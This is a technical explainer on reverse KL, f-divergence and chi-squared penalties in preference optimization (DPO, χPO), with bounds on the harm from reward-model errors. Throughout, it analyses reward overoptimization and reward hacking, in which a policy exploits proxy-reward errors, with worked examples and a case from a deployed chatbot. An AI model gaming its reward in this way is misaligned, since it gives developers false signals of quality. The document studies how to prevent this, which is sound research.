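# Alternatives to the Reverse KL Penalty in Preference Optimization

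## Preference optimization, reward errors and the reverse KL penalty

Preference optimization methods fine-tune a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then collect comparisons between pairs of its answers and train on those. The comparisons cover only a small fraction of what the model could write, so any score developers derive from them is wrong for some responses, and training hard to raise the score tends to push the model toward those responses. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from the starting model, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers have proposed other penalties to replace or supplement it. Judging them requires knowing where the logarithm in the standard method comes from and what changes when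 another function replaces it.

### The regularized objective and its optimum

In this section, x is a prompt and y is a complete response. The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, y_w and y_l, where a labeler preferred y_w.

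The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns such pairs into a score. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward advantage of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and an advantage of 3 means 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Developers fit a reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. Its output is a proxy reward; the true reward is the quality it stands for.

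Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where both averages run over the policy's own responses and β, the regularization strength, sets the weight of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty to keep a language model from moving too far from the original. A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for it: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

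The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Fix a prompt and take out a factor of −β:

E[r] − β·E[log(π/π_ref)] = −β·E[log π − log(π_ref·exp(r/β))].

The product π_ref·exp(r/β) does not sum to one over responses. Call its sum Z(x), the normalizing constant, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

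π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π_β the objective equals

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β).

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so π_β is the unique optimum. It reweights each response's original probability by an exponential in its reward. The argument assumes that π can be any distribution, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution exactly.

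### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Running reinforcement learning on this objective means sampling from the model throughout training. The closed form offers no direct shortcut either, since Z(x) sums over every possible response and is too expensive to estimate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around both difficulties by reading the formula backwards. Take the logarithm of the optimum and solve for the reward:

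r(x, y) = β·log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Write u for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which measures how much likelier a response has become. Putting the trainable policy in place of π_β and fitting by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

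L = −E[log σ(β·log u(y_w) − β·log u(y_l))].

This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. Its gradient raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with most weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. The loss has no penalty term, and the reverse KL appears only as the logarithm, the link function that converts a density ratio into an implicit reward. A different divergence in the original objective would lead to a different link function. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists such changes as one branch of DPO variants.

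### Overoptimization

Everything above treats r as given, but in practice r is an estimate of the true reward. Overoptimization occurs when training optimizes this proxy too far and the policy exploits its errors, so that true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

Stiennon and colleagues produced an early example with a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying β, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even as the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments. A later and larger reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Other humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model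 did so only 62.6% of the time, so a policy trained on its scores gets some reward for length that readers do not want.

Errors of this sort still reach deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a growing habit of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above answers without them. The habit then spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. This case is milder than the summaries, since no evaluation score fell, but it shows that a model can gain reward from a small error that nobody foresaw.

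The formula for π_β shows why a KL penalty alone may not prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a prompt with three possible responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy ranks the first two correctly but overrates the rare third. With illustrative proxy scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 (not the paper's own), the exact optimum is as follows.

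| β | Probability of the third response | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Proxy reward rises with each row of the table. True quality also rises at first, because the proxy is right about the two common responses, but falls as the rare response comes to dominate. Every row is an exact solution of the regularized objective, so better optimization would not help. A larger β would, and in this example a well-chosen β gives higher true quality than no training. It is harder to determine whether other penalties outperform a reverse KL penalty with a well-chosen β than whether they outperform one with a badly chosen β.

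Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They attribute overoptimization to labeled data that do not cover every response the policy might give, so the policy can drift toward responses on which the reward model was never checked. DPO has the same problem, even though it does not use a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization occurs across alignment methods and model sizes, and can begin before training has finished one pass through the data.

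### Other ways to measure the distance

Most of the proposed replacements are f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of π from π_ref is the average of f(u) over responses drawn from π_ref, where u is a response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. When π equals π_ref, u is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The shape of f determines which departures from π_ref are penalized most.

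The derivative f′ carries this information in a usable form. Maximize E[r] − β·D_f(π, π_ref), with a multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, and every response that keeps some probability satisfies

r(x, y) = β·f′(u) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which recovers the DPO link. For other divergences, f′ is the natural candidate for the link, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Reverse KL* when this substitution is valid. The formulas below follow their conventions. The last three columns give f′ for a response whose probability has fallen by a factor of 100, stayed the same, or risen by a factor of 100.

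| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | u = 0.01 | u = 1 | u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −3.61 | 1 | 5.61 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −3.92 | 0 | 0.68 |
| α family, 0 < α < 1 (values for α = ½) | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −18 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | −0.5 | jumps | 0.5 |
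| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −1.98 | 0 | 198 |

Only the gaps between columns matter, since a constant added to f′ cancels in the same way as log Z(x). Suppose one response stays at u = 1. For the optimum to make a second response a hundred times likelier, its proxy reward must be 4.6β higher under reverse KL, 198β higher under chi-squared, and 0.99β higher under forward KL. Under forward KL, no increase in probability requires more than β. The order reverses for decreases. To become a hundred times rarer, a response must score 4.6β lower under reverse KL, 99β lower under forward KL, and only 1.98β lower under chi-squared. Chi-squared thus strongly limits increases in probability and forward KL strongly limits decreases, while reverse KL treats the two symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. Jensen–Shannon behaves much like reverse KL when a response's probability falls toward zero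 and much like forward KL when it grows. Total variation barely distinguishes a small change from an enormous one.

The reward hacking in the three-response example is inflation. In the example's last row, the bad response has a density ratio of 34, and the policy has a reverse KL of 2.3 but a chi-squared divergence of 22.8. The basic argument for chi-squared is that, at the same β, it penalizes inflation far more heavily than reverse KL does. For the same reason, comparing two divergences at equal β is not very informative.

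Papers define these divergences differently. Here, reverse KL always means KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the policy's samples, and forward KL means KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over the reference's samples. When the policy is fitted to some other target distribution, forward KL means KL(target‖π). Some papers swap the names. The chi-squared divergence here is the average of (u − 1)², as in Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half, which makes the derivative u − 1, so a coefficient β in their convention equals β/2 in this one. They also write the penalty as the policy's average density ratio, which is one plus the average of (u − 1)², without the factor of one half, and so leads to the same optimum once β is rescaled. The Jensen–Shannon row gives twice the usual Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the α family, α near 0 approaches reverse KL and α near 1 approaches forward KL.

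### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The most common argument for forward KL is that it preserves more diversity. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and usually illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Reverse KL averages over the fitted curve, so it penalizes placing probability where the target has almost none, and the best fit sits on one peak. Forward KL averages over the target, so it penalizes placing too little probability anywhere the target has some, and the best fit stretches across both peaks and the low-probability region between them.

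Both behaviors occur because the bell curve cannot match the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* with a distribution that can assign each point its own probability, and both divergences recovered the two peaks.

When the restriction does bind, the effect can be large. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with bigram policies, in which each token depends only on the one before. The policies were trained from eight random base models toward a target that no bigram policy can match. With a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but their entropy was close to zero and the forward KL from the target was 5.86. The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL covered the target better, reducing that figure to 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs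 were valid. Large language models are far more flexible than bigram policies, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to them.

The two labels also need not describe the optimum of a reward-maximizing objective. Training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to fitting π_β, and a flexible enough policy will match π_β however many peaks it has, but π_β itself may have only one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one ends up more than 10^43 times as likely. If two responses have equal rewards, they keep the ratio they had under π_ref, whatever β is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every response some probability as long as π_ref does, and concludes that the penalty rules out mode collapse. The proof is correct,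 but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a response with probability 10^−43 will never be sampled.

Replacing the penalty with β·KL(π_ref‖π) does not turn training into a mass-covering fit. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of that objective is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, and that its optimum can still concentrate on a single peak. The mass-covering intuition applies to fitting a chosen target by forward KL, which is a different procedure from penalizing forward KL from the reference.

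### Terms beside the divergence

Some proposals keep the divergence and add another term to the loss. A supervised likelihood term rewards the policy for keeping good responses probable. DPO alone does not ensure this, because its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and both can fall together. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across responses. The reverse KL penalty already includes an entropy term, since −KL(π‖π_ref) equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that π_ref assigns to the policy's responses, but a separate bonus lets developers increase the weight on entropy alone. Penalties on the occupancy measure, the discounted distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, are meant for tasks with many steps, where small changes in each action can eventually lead to situations the reference policy would rarely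 reach.

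## How a divergence limits the harm from reward errors

Keeping a policy close to π_ref protects against reward errors only if it keeps those errors small on the policy's own responses. The error e(x, y) is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Developers fit the reward model to responses from π_ref, so at best they know that e is small on average over those responses. After training, the proxy overstates the policy's true reward by the average of e over the policy's responses. How far this average can exceed the average over π_ref's responses depends on which divergence the penalty limits.

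### The chi-squared bound

An average over π equals a weighted average over π_ref, with the density ratio u as the weight:

E_π[e] = E_ref[u·e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Since u averages 1 under π_ref, the average of (u − 1)² is the average of u² minus 1, so E_ref[u²] = 1 + χ². Therefore

E_π[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²)·E_ref[e²]).

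The bound uses only one fact about the errors, their mean square under π_ref. It can't be improved without knowing more, because the two sides are equal whenever u is proportional to e. Since a constant error is harmless, one can also subtract the mean first and bound the change in average error:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √(χ²·Var_ref(e)).

Huang and colleagues base their guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization on this property. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a related bound from the correlation between proxy and true reward.

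### The KL bound

The corresponding result for reverse KL is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It follows from the fact that the regularized objective never exceeds its optimum, β·log Z. Put e in place of r and 1/λ in place of β, and for every λ > 0

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ.

Here the mean square has given way to an exponential average, which is far more sensitive to rare large errors. If e is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then log E_ref[exp(λ(e − E_ref[e]))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for some constant σ², the variance factor. The best choice of λ then gives

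E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √(2σ²·KL(π‖π_ref)).

If the tails are so heavy that the exponential average is infinite for every λ > 0, the inequality gives no limit.

### Moving 1% of the probability

Suppose π_ref gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁹, and training moves 1% of the policy's probability onto it. The density ratio for that response is then 10⁷. Reverse KL rises by 0.01·log(10⁷) + 0.99·log(0.99), or about 0.15 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises by about 10⁻⁹·(10⁷)², or 100,000.

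Suppose the response has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1,000, and the proxy is exactly right everywhere else. Under π_ref, the mean squared error is only 10⁻⁹·1,000² = 0.001. After the shift, the average error is 0.01·1,000 = 10. The chi-squared bound is also √(100,000·0.001) = 10. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 10 would have kept the average error below about 0.11.

Limiting both the mean squared error and the KL does not limit the average error. If the response is rarer, with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and its error is larger, at one million, the mean squared error is still 0.001. Moving half a percent of the probability to that response gives a KL of about 0.14 nats, slightly less than before, but the average error is now 5,000.

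With penalties instead of limits, the shift raises proxy reward by 10 and adds a penalty of 0.15β under reverse KL or 100,000β under chi-squared. It therefore improves the objective at any β below about 66 under reverse KL, but only below 0.0001 under chi-squared. A fairer comparison uses the best β for each divergence. In this comparison, π_ref splits nearly all its probability equally between two ordinary responses, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and the proxy scores both correctly. The table shows how much probability the exact optimum puts on the better response.

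| Proxy reward of the worthless response | Best β for reverse KL | Better response, reverse KL | Better response, chi-squared at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 54% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 50.3% | over 99.99% |

When the reward error is 1,000, a reverse KL penalty strong enough to suppress the worthless response also prevents almost all useful learning. A chi-squared penalty avoids this problem because, at its optimum, a response's density ratio rises in proportion to reward rather than exponentially.

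The example favors chi-squared because the whole error is on one very rare response. If π_ref gave the overrated response a probability of 10%, moving the policy entirely onto it would produce a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL of 2.3, and neither would do much to prevent the move. The example also shows that the premise is hard to verify, since a test set of a million responses would almost certainly miss the one bad response and give an estimated mean squared error of zero.

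### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) generalize this kind of example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. They prove that if the reward under π_ref is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any reward level M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a reverse KL below ε.

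The proof constructs the policy by picking a high threshold t and rescaling the probability of all responses scoring above t so that it totals c/t, for a constant c. Since each of these responses scores above t, together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is their original total probability. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises while the gain in reward remains. Increasing c makes the gain as large as desired. The result also applies to language models, because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over responses, some policy produces it.

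If true reward is light-tailed, a vanishing KL also forces average true reward back to its level under π_ref. Such a policy has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the model before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL would more likely grow together, which might let true reward rise too.

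Their result for light tails is more favorable. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls to zero.

Independence is essential. In one of their examples true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores mostly selects for large errors, and average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among responses with large errors, those with true reward near 1 need the least error to pass a high threshold.)

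Penalties on higher powers of the density ratio avoid the heavy-tail problem. The Rényi divergence of order α is log(E_ref[u^α])/(α − 1). It approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and never decreases as α rises. A chi-squared limit of C therefore limits reverse KL to log(1 + C), but the 1% example shows that a limit on reverse KL doesn't similarly limit chi-squared. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any order above 1, a limit on the Rényi divergence gives a finite limit on the gain in proxy reward. The proof assumes that the chance of a reward beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K and θ can be any positive constants. With θ below 1, this includes many heavy-tailed rewards, but not those with power-law tails. The chi-squared bound covers power-law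 tails too, if the mean squared error is finite. A finite limit on proxy gains rules out the catastrophic case, but it doesn't show that true reward improves.

### Are light tails or bounded rewards enough?

A defender of reverse KL can reply that real reward models may have no heavy tails, and that developers can clip any score to a fixed range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024; journal version by Mroueh and Nitsure, 2025) applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the reward itself. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under π_ref with variance factor σ², no policy can gain more than √(2σ²·KL) in average reward, however it was trained. Slightly heavier "sub-gamma" tails add a term proportional to KL. The square-root bound explains why earlier experiments found that proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of KL.

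The paper's Rényi version uses orders between 0 and 1, where the divergence is smaller than reverse KL, and it also needs the tails under the trained policy. If the reward has variance factor σ_π² there and σ_ref² under π_ref, the gain is at most

√(2·((1 − α)·σ_π² + α·σ_ref²)·D_α(π‖π_ref)/α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi bound becomes the reverse KL bound, and as α approaches 0, it becomes √(2σ_π²·KL(π_ref‖π)), which uses forward KL. When the trained policy's rewards have thin tails, the Rényi bounds can limit reward gains more tightly than the reverse KL bound alone. Zhang and colleagues instead use orders above 1 to bound reward gains where reverse KL provides no bound.

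A ceiling on proxy gains doesn't guarantee anything about true reward. Mroueh derives a bound on true reward that falls below the proxy's bound, but only by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows with distance from π_ref. The result is consistent with overoptimization but can't be used to predict when it begins.

The difficulty with the defender's reply is that the variance factor can be far larger than the variance. Any error confined to a finite range is sub-Gaussian, including the error of 1,000 in the 1% example. Its variance under π_ref is 0.001, but its smallest valid variance factor is about 24,000, which gives a bound of 85 on an average error that is actually 10. Clipping rewards to a narrow range helps, since no error can then exceed the width of the range. But if errors span a range of width 1, the general KL bound is √(KL/2), which exceeds 1 once KL passes 2 nats and so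 adds nothing to the limit already set by the range.

Light tails and clipping rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but ordinary overoptimization can still occur, even when errors are small. In the earlier example with three responses, all proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, yet average error rises by 0.42 between the untrained model and the optimum at β = 0.05, which is enough to lower true quality. The chi-squared bound on the change in error is 0.49. The KL bound based on the range of the errors is 0.74, which is uninformative because that range is only 0.7.

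### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

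Since random samples rarely reach the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, and its KL divergence from π_ref would be 13.35 nats. The divergence in the 1% example was only 0.15 nats because the reference probability there was 10⁻⁹, whereas here it was around exp(−1,340). Reverse KL therefore does deter gibberish that π_ref would essentially never write, but it deters less when the exploit is fluent text that π_ref writes occasionally.

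These measurements make heavy-tailed errors less likely for the two models but do not rule them out. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the measurements are of rewards, which give only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. Kwa and colleagues also note that overoptimization occurs in practice even though rewards look light-tailed, and they suspect that errors depend on true reward.

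Later measurements have not settled the question. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they first scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, whereas the theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns rare, enormous scores.

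Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also trained a small Qwen model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. With a reverse KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the second model's scores leveled off. All the runs used β = 1, so part of the difference may come from the Rényi penalties being stronger at the same β. The experiment also measured tails under the trained policy, while the theorems concern tails under π_ref. Still, it shows that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and give extreme scores to text that an optimizer finds.

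### The cost of a chi-squared limit

The main objection to chi-squared is that it forbids too much, especially over long responses. Suppose π_ref chooses between two equally likely wordings at 500 places in a response, and training shifts each choice independently to 60–40. Each shift adds 0.02 nats of KL, for a total of 10, but it also multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.04, which brings it to about 330 million after all 500. This mild change of style therefore has a far larger chi-squared divergence than moving 1% of the probability onto the worthless response. Any chi-squared limit loose enough to allow the new style would also allow that response, and the bound on average error would be 18,000 times the root mean squared error under π_ref. A KL limit of 10 nats would also allow both changes, so neither limit separates the harmless change from the harmful one.

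The objection is weaker for policies that select among whole responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Mroueh shows that, under a mild condition on the reward, the resulting policy has a reverse KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 100, these bounds are about 3.6 and 49, regardless of response length. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, choosing the best of 100 responses raises the average proxy reward by about 2.5 standard deviations. A policy can therefore improve substantially within a modest chi-squared limit, as long as π_ref already produces good responses reasonably often.

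The objection is harder to answer for skills that π_ref almost never shows. Huang and colleagues find that when rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest density ratio at the optimum grows roughly as 1 + R/β under a penalty that combines chi-squared with reverse KL, and can grow as exp(R/β) under reverse KL alone. Making a response ten million times more likely thus requires R/β of about 16 under reverse KL, but about ten million under the combined penalty. A divergence depends only on probabilities, so it penalizes a correct proof with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ as much as an equally rare worthless response.

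Hsu and colleagues observed this kind of drawback when selecting among up to 1,024 sampled responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best-of-n eventually chose worse answers as the number of samples grew. A selection rule based on chi-squared avoided that decline but stopped improving early. A rule that adjusted between KL and chi-squared for each prompt achieved higher true reward than the chi-squared rule.

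## Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO. Huang and colleagues changed one function in DPO's loss. DPO turns a density ratio u into an implicit reward using log u, while χPO uses u + log u. They proved that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses are reasonably common under π_ref. DPO has no such guarantee. Like DPO, χPO trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons.

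### Why chi-squared needs some KL

DPO depends on being able to recover each response's reward from its density ratio, up to a constant for the prompt. A pure chi-squared penalty makes this impossible. In the convention of Huang and colleagues, f(u) = ½(u − 1)² and f′(u) = u − 1, and the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has

u = max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/β),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Any response whose reward is more than β below λ gets a probability of exactly zero. Two such responses have the same density ratio even if one is much worse than the other, so the policy no longer contains their rewards.

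Suppose π_ref splits its probability equally between two responses whose rewards differ by 1, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy puts all its probability on the better response, so the density ratios are 2 and 0. The link u − 1 converts these into a reward difference of 0.1·(2 − 0) = 0.2. No policy over these two responses can produce a larger difference, so the model can predict at most a 55% chance that the better response wins, when the true chance is 73%. Maximum likelihood would then fit a model that can't match the data.

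Reverse KL avoids the problem because log u falls without limit as u approaches zero, so the optimum never removes a response entirely. Wang and colleagues had assumed this property when they extended DPO to other divergences. Huang and colleagues restore it by adding reverse KL to the penalty:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, f′(u) = u + log u.

The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence plus the reverse KL. In the two-response example, the worse response keeps a probability of about 0.03%, and the new link recovers the reward difference of 1 exactly. The weight on the KL term hardly matters to the theory. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee, up to a constant factor, for the link u + γ log u with any γ in (0, 1].

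### The χPO loss

Putting the new link into the Bradley–Terry model gives the χPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(clip(β·φ(u(y_w)) − β·φ(u(y_l))))], with φ(u) = u + log u.

The clip function limits values to between −2R and 2R, where R is the width of the range of true rewards. Two true rewards can't differ by more than R, so clipping doesn't affect the ideal policy. It also removes any incentive to push an implicit reward difference beyond 2R.

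A small change in a response's log-probability changes DPO's log u by the same amount, but changes χPO's u + log u by 1 + u times as much. At the start of training u is 1 for every response, so χPO initially behaves like DPO with β doubled. For a response that has become a hundred times more likely, the factor is 101. A slight further increase then produces a large implicit reward, after which raising that response's probability barely reduces the loss. As a response's probability falls toward zero, the factor approaches 1 and χPO behaves like DPO at the same β.

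The extra term also explains the limit on density ratios mentioned in the previous section. Density ratios average 1 under π_ref, so some response must have u ≤ 1 and therefore φ(u) ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so no response can have φ(u) above 1 + R/β. Since φ(u) is at least u whenever u ≥ 1,

u ≤ 1 + R/β.

Under reverse KL alone, the same argument gives only u ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, compared with 11 when the chi-squared term is included. Under either penalty, a response can become rarer by a factor of up to exp(R/β).

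### The guarantee

The theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π*, called the comparator. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward. How well the data cover the comparator is measured by

C* = the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the comparator's own responses,

which equals 1 + χ²(π*, π_ref) in the convention used here. A comparator that always gives a response with reference probability ½ has C* = 2. One that always gives a response with reference probability 10⁻⁹ has C* = 10⁹.

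Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, every comparator satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C*·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C* + V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/(β·n).

The symbol ≲ hides constant factors. Here n is the number of comparisons, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, assumed finite for simplicity. V is the largest difference between the implicit rewards that any one of these policies assigns to two responses to the same prompt.

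The second term is bias, because a larger β limits improvements that the data support. The third is the loss from overoptimization, which grows as β shrinks. With the best β for a given comparator, both are at most of the same order as the first term, so the total loss is proportional to √(C*/n).

This bound depends only on the comparator's coverage, a property known as single-policy concentrability. The known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. One policy that favors a response with reference probability 10⁻⁹ is enough to make such a guarantee useless, even if that policy isn't the comparator. Since π_ref has C* = 1, the χPO theorem also implies that, with enough data and a suitable β, training can't leave the model much worse than it started.

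### Why the proof works

The proof treats the learned policy's implicit reward, r̂ = β·(u + log u), as an ordinary reward model. Minimizing the χPO loss is then maximum likelihood estimation, so standard statistical results bound ε², the mean squared error of the reward differences on pairs drawn from π_ref, by a term of order V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The learned policy is also exactly optimal for r̂ under the mixed penalty by the definition of r̂, because a reward equal to β·f′(u) satisfies the condition for an optimum. Its penalized score under r̂ is therefore at least as high as the comparator's. The learned policy can still have a lower true reward, because the score may underrate the comparator or overrate the learned policy.

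The comparator's score is too low by at most about ε√C*, from estimation error, plus β·C*, from the penalty. For the learned policy, let Ĉ be one plus its own chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, r̂ overrates it by at most about ε√Ĉ. But the score has already subtracted β·(Ĉ − 1)/2 as a penalty, and

ε√Ĉ − β·Ĉ/2 ≤ ε²/(2β)

however large Ĉ is. (The leftover β/2 is no larger than the bias term.) The penalty thus cancels the error that comes from the learned policy's own drift, and Ĉ disappears from the result. A reverse KL penalty would subtract only β·KL, and √Ĉ can be vastly larger than the KL.

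This is a form of pessimism, which means scoring responses lower when the data contain little information about them. Earlier pessimistic methods usually needed an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a large language model. χPO uses a response's rarity under π_ref instead.

### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses. Two of the responses are rare, with reference probabilities of 1/(2n) each, so a dataset of n comparisons can miss both. With n = 10, this happens about 12% of the time. The training procedure selects between two reward functions that differ only on the rare responses, so a dataset that lacks those responses can't show which function is right. The table gives the exact optimum of each method at β = 0.1 when the wrong function is selected.

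| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | π_ref | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |

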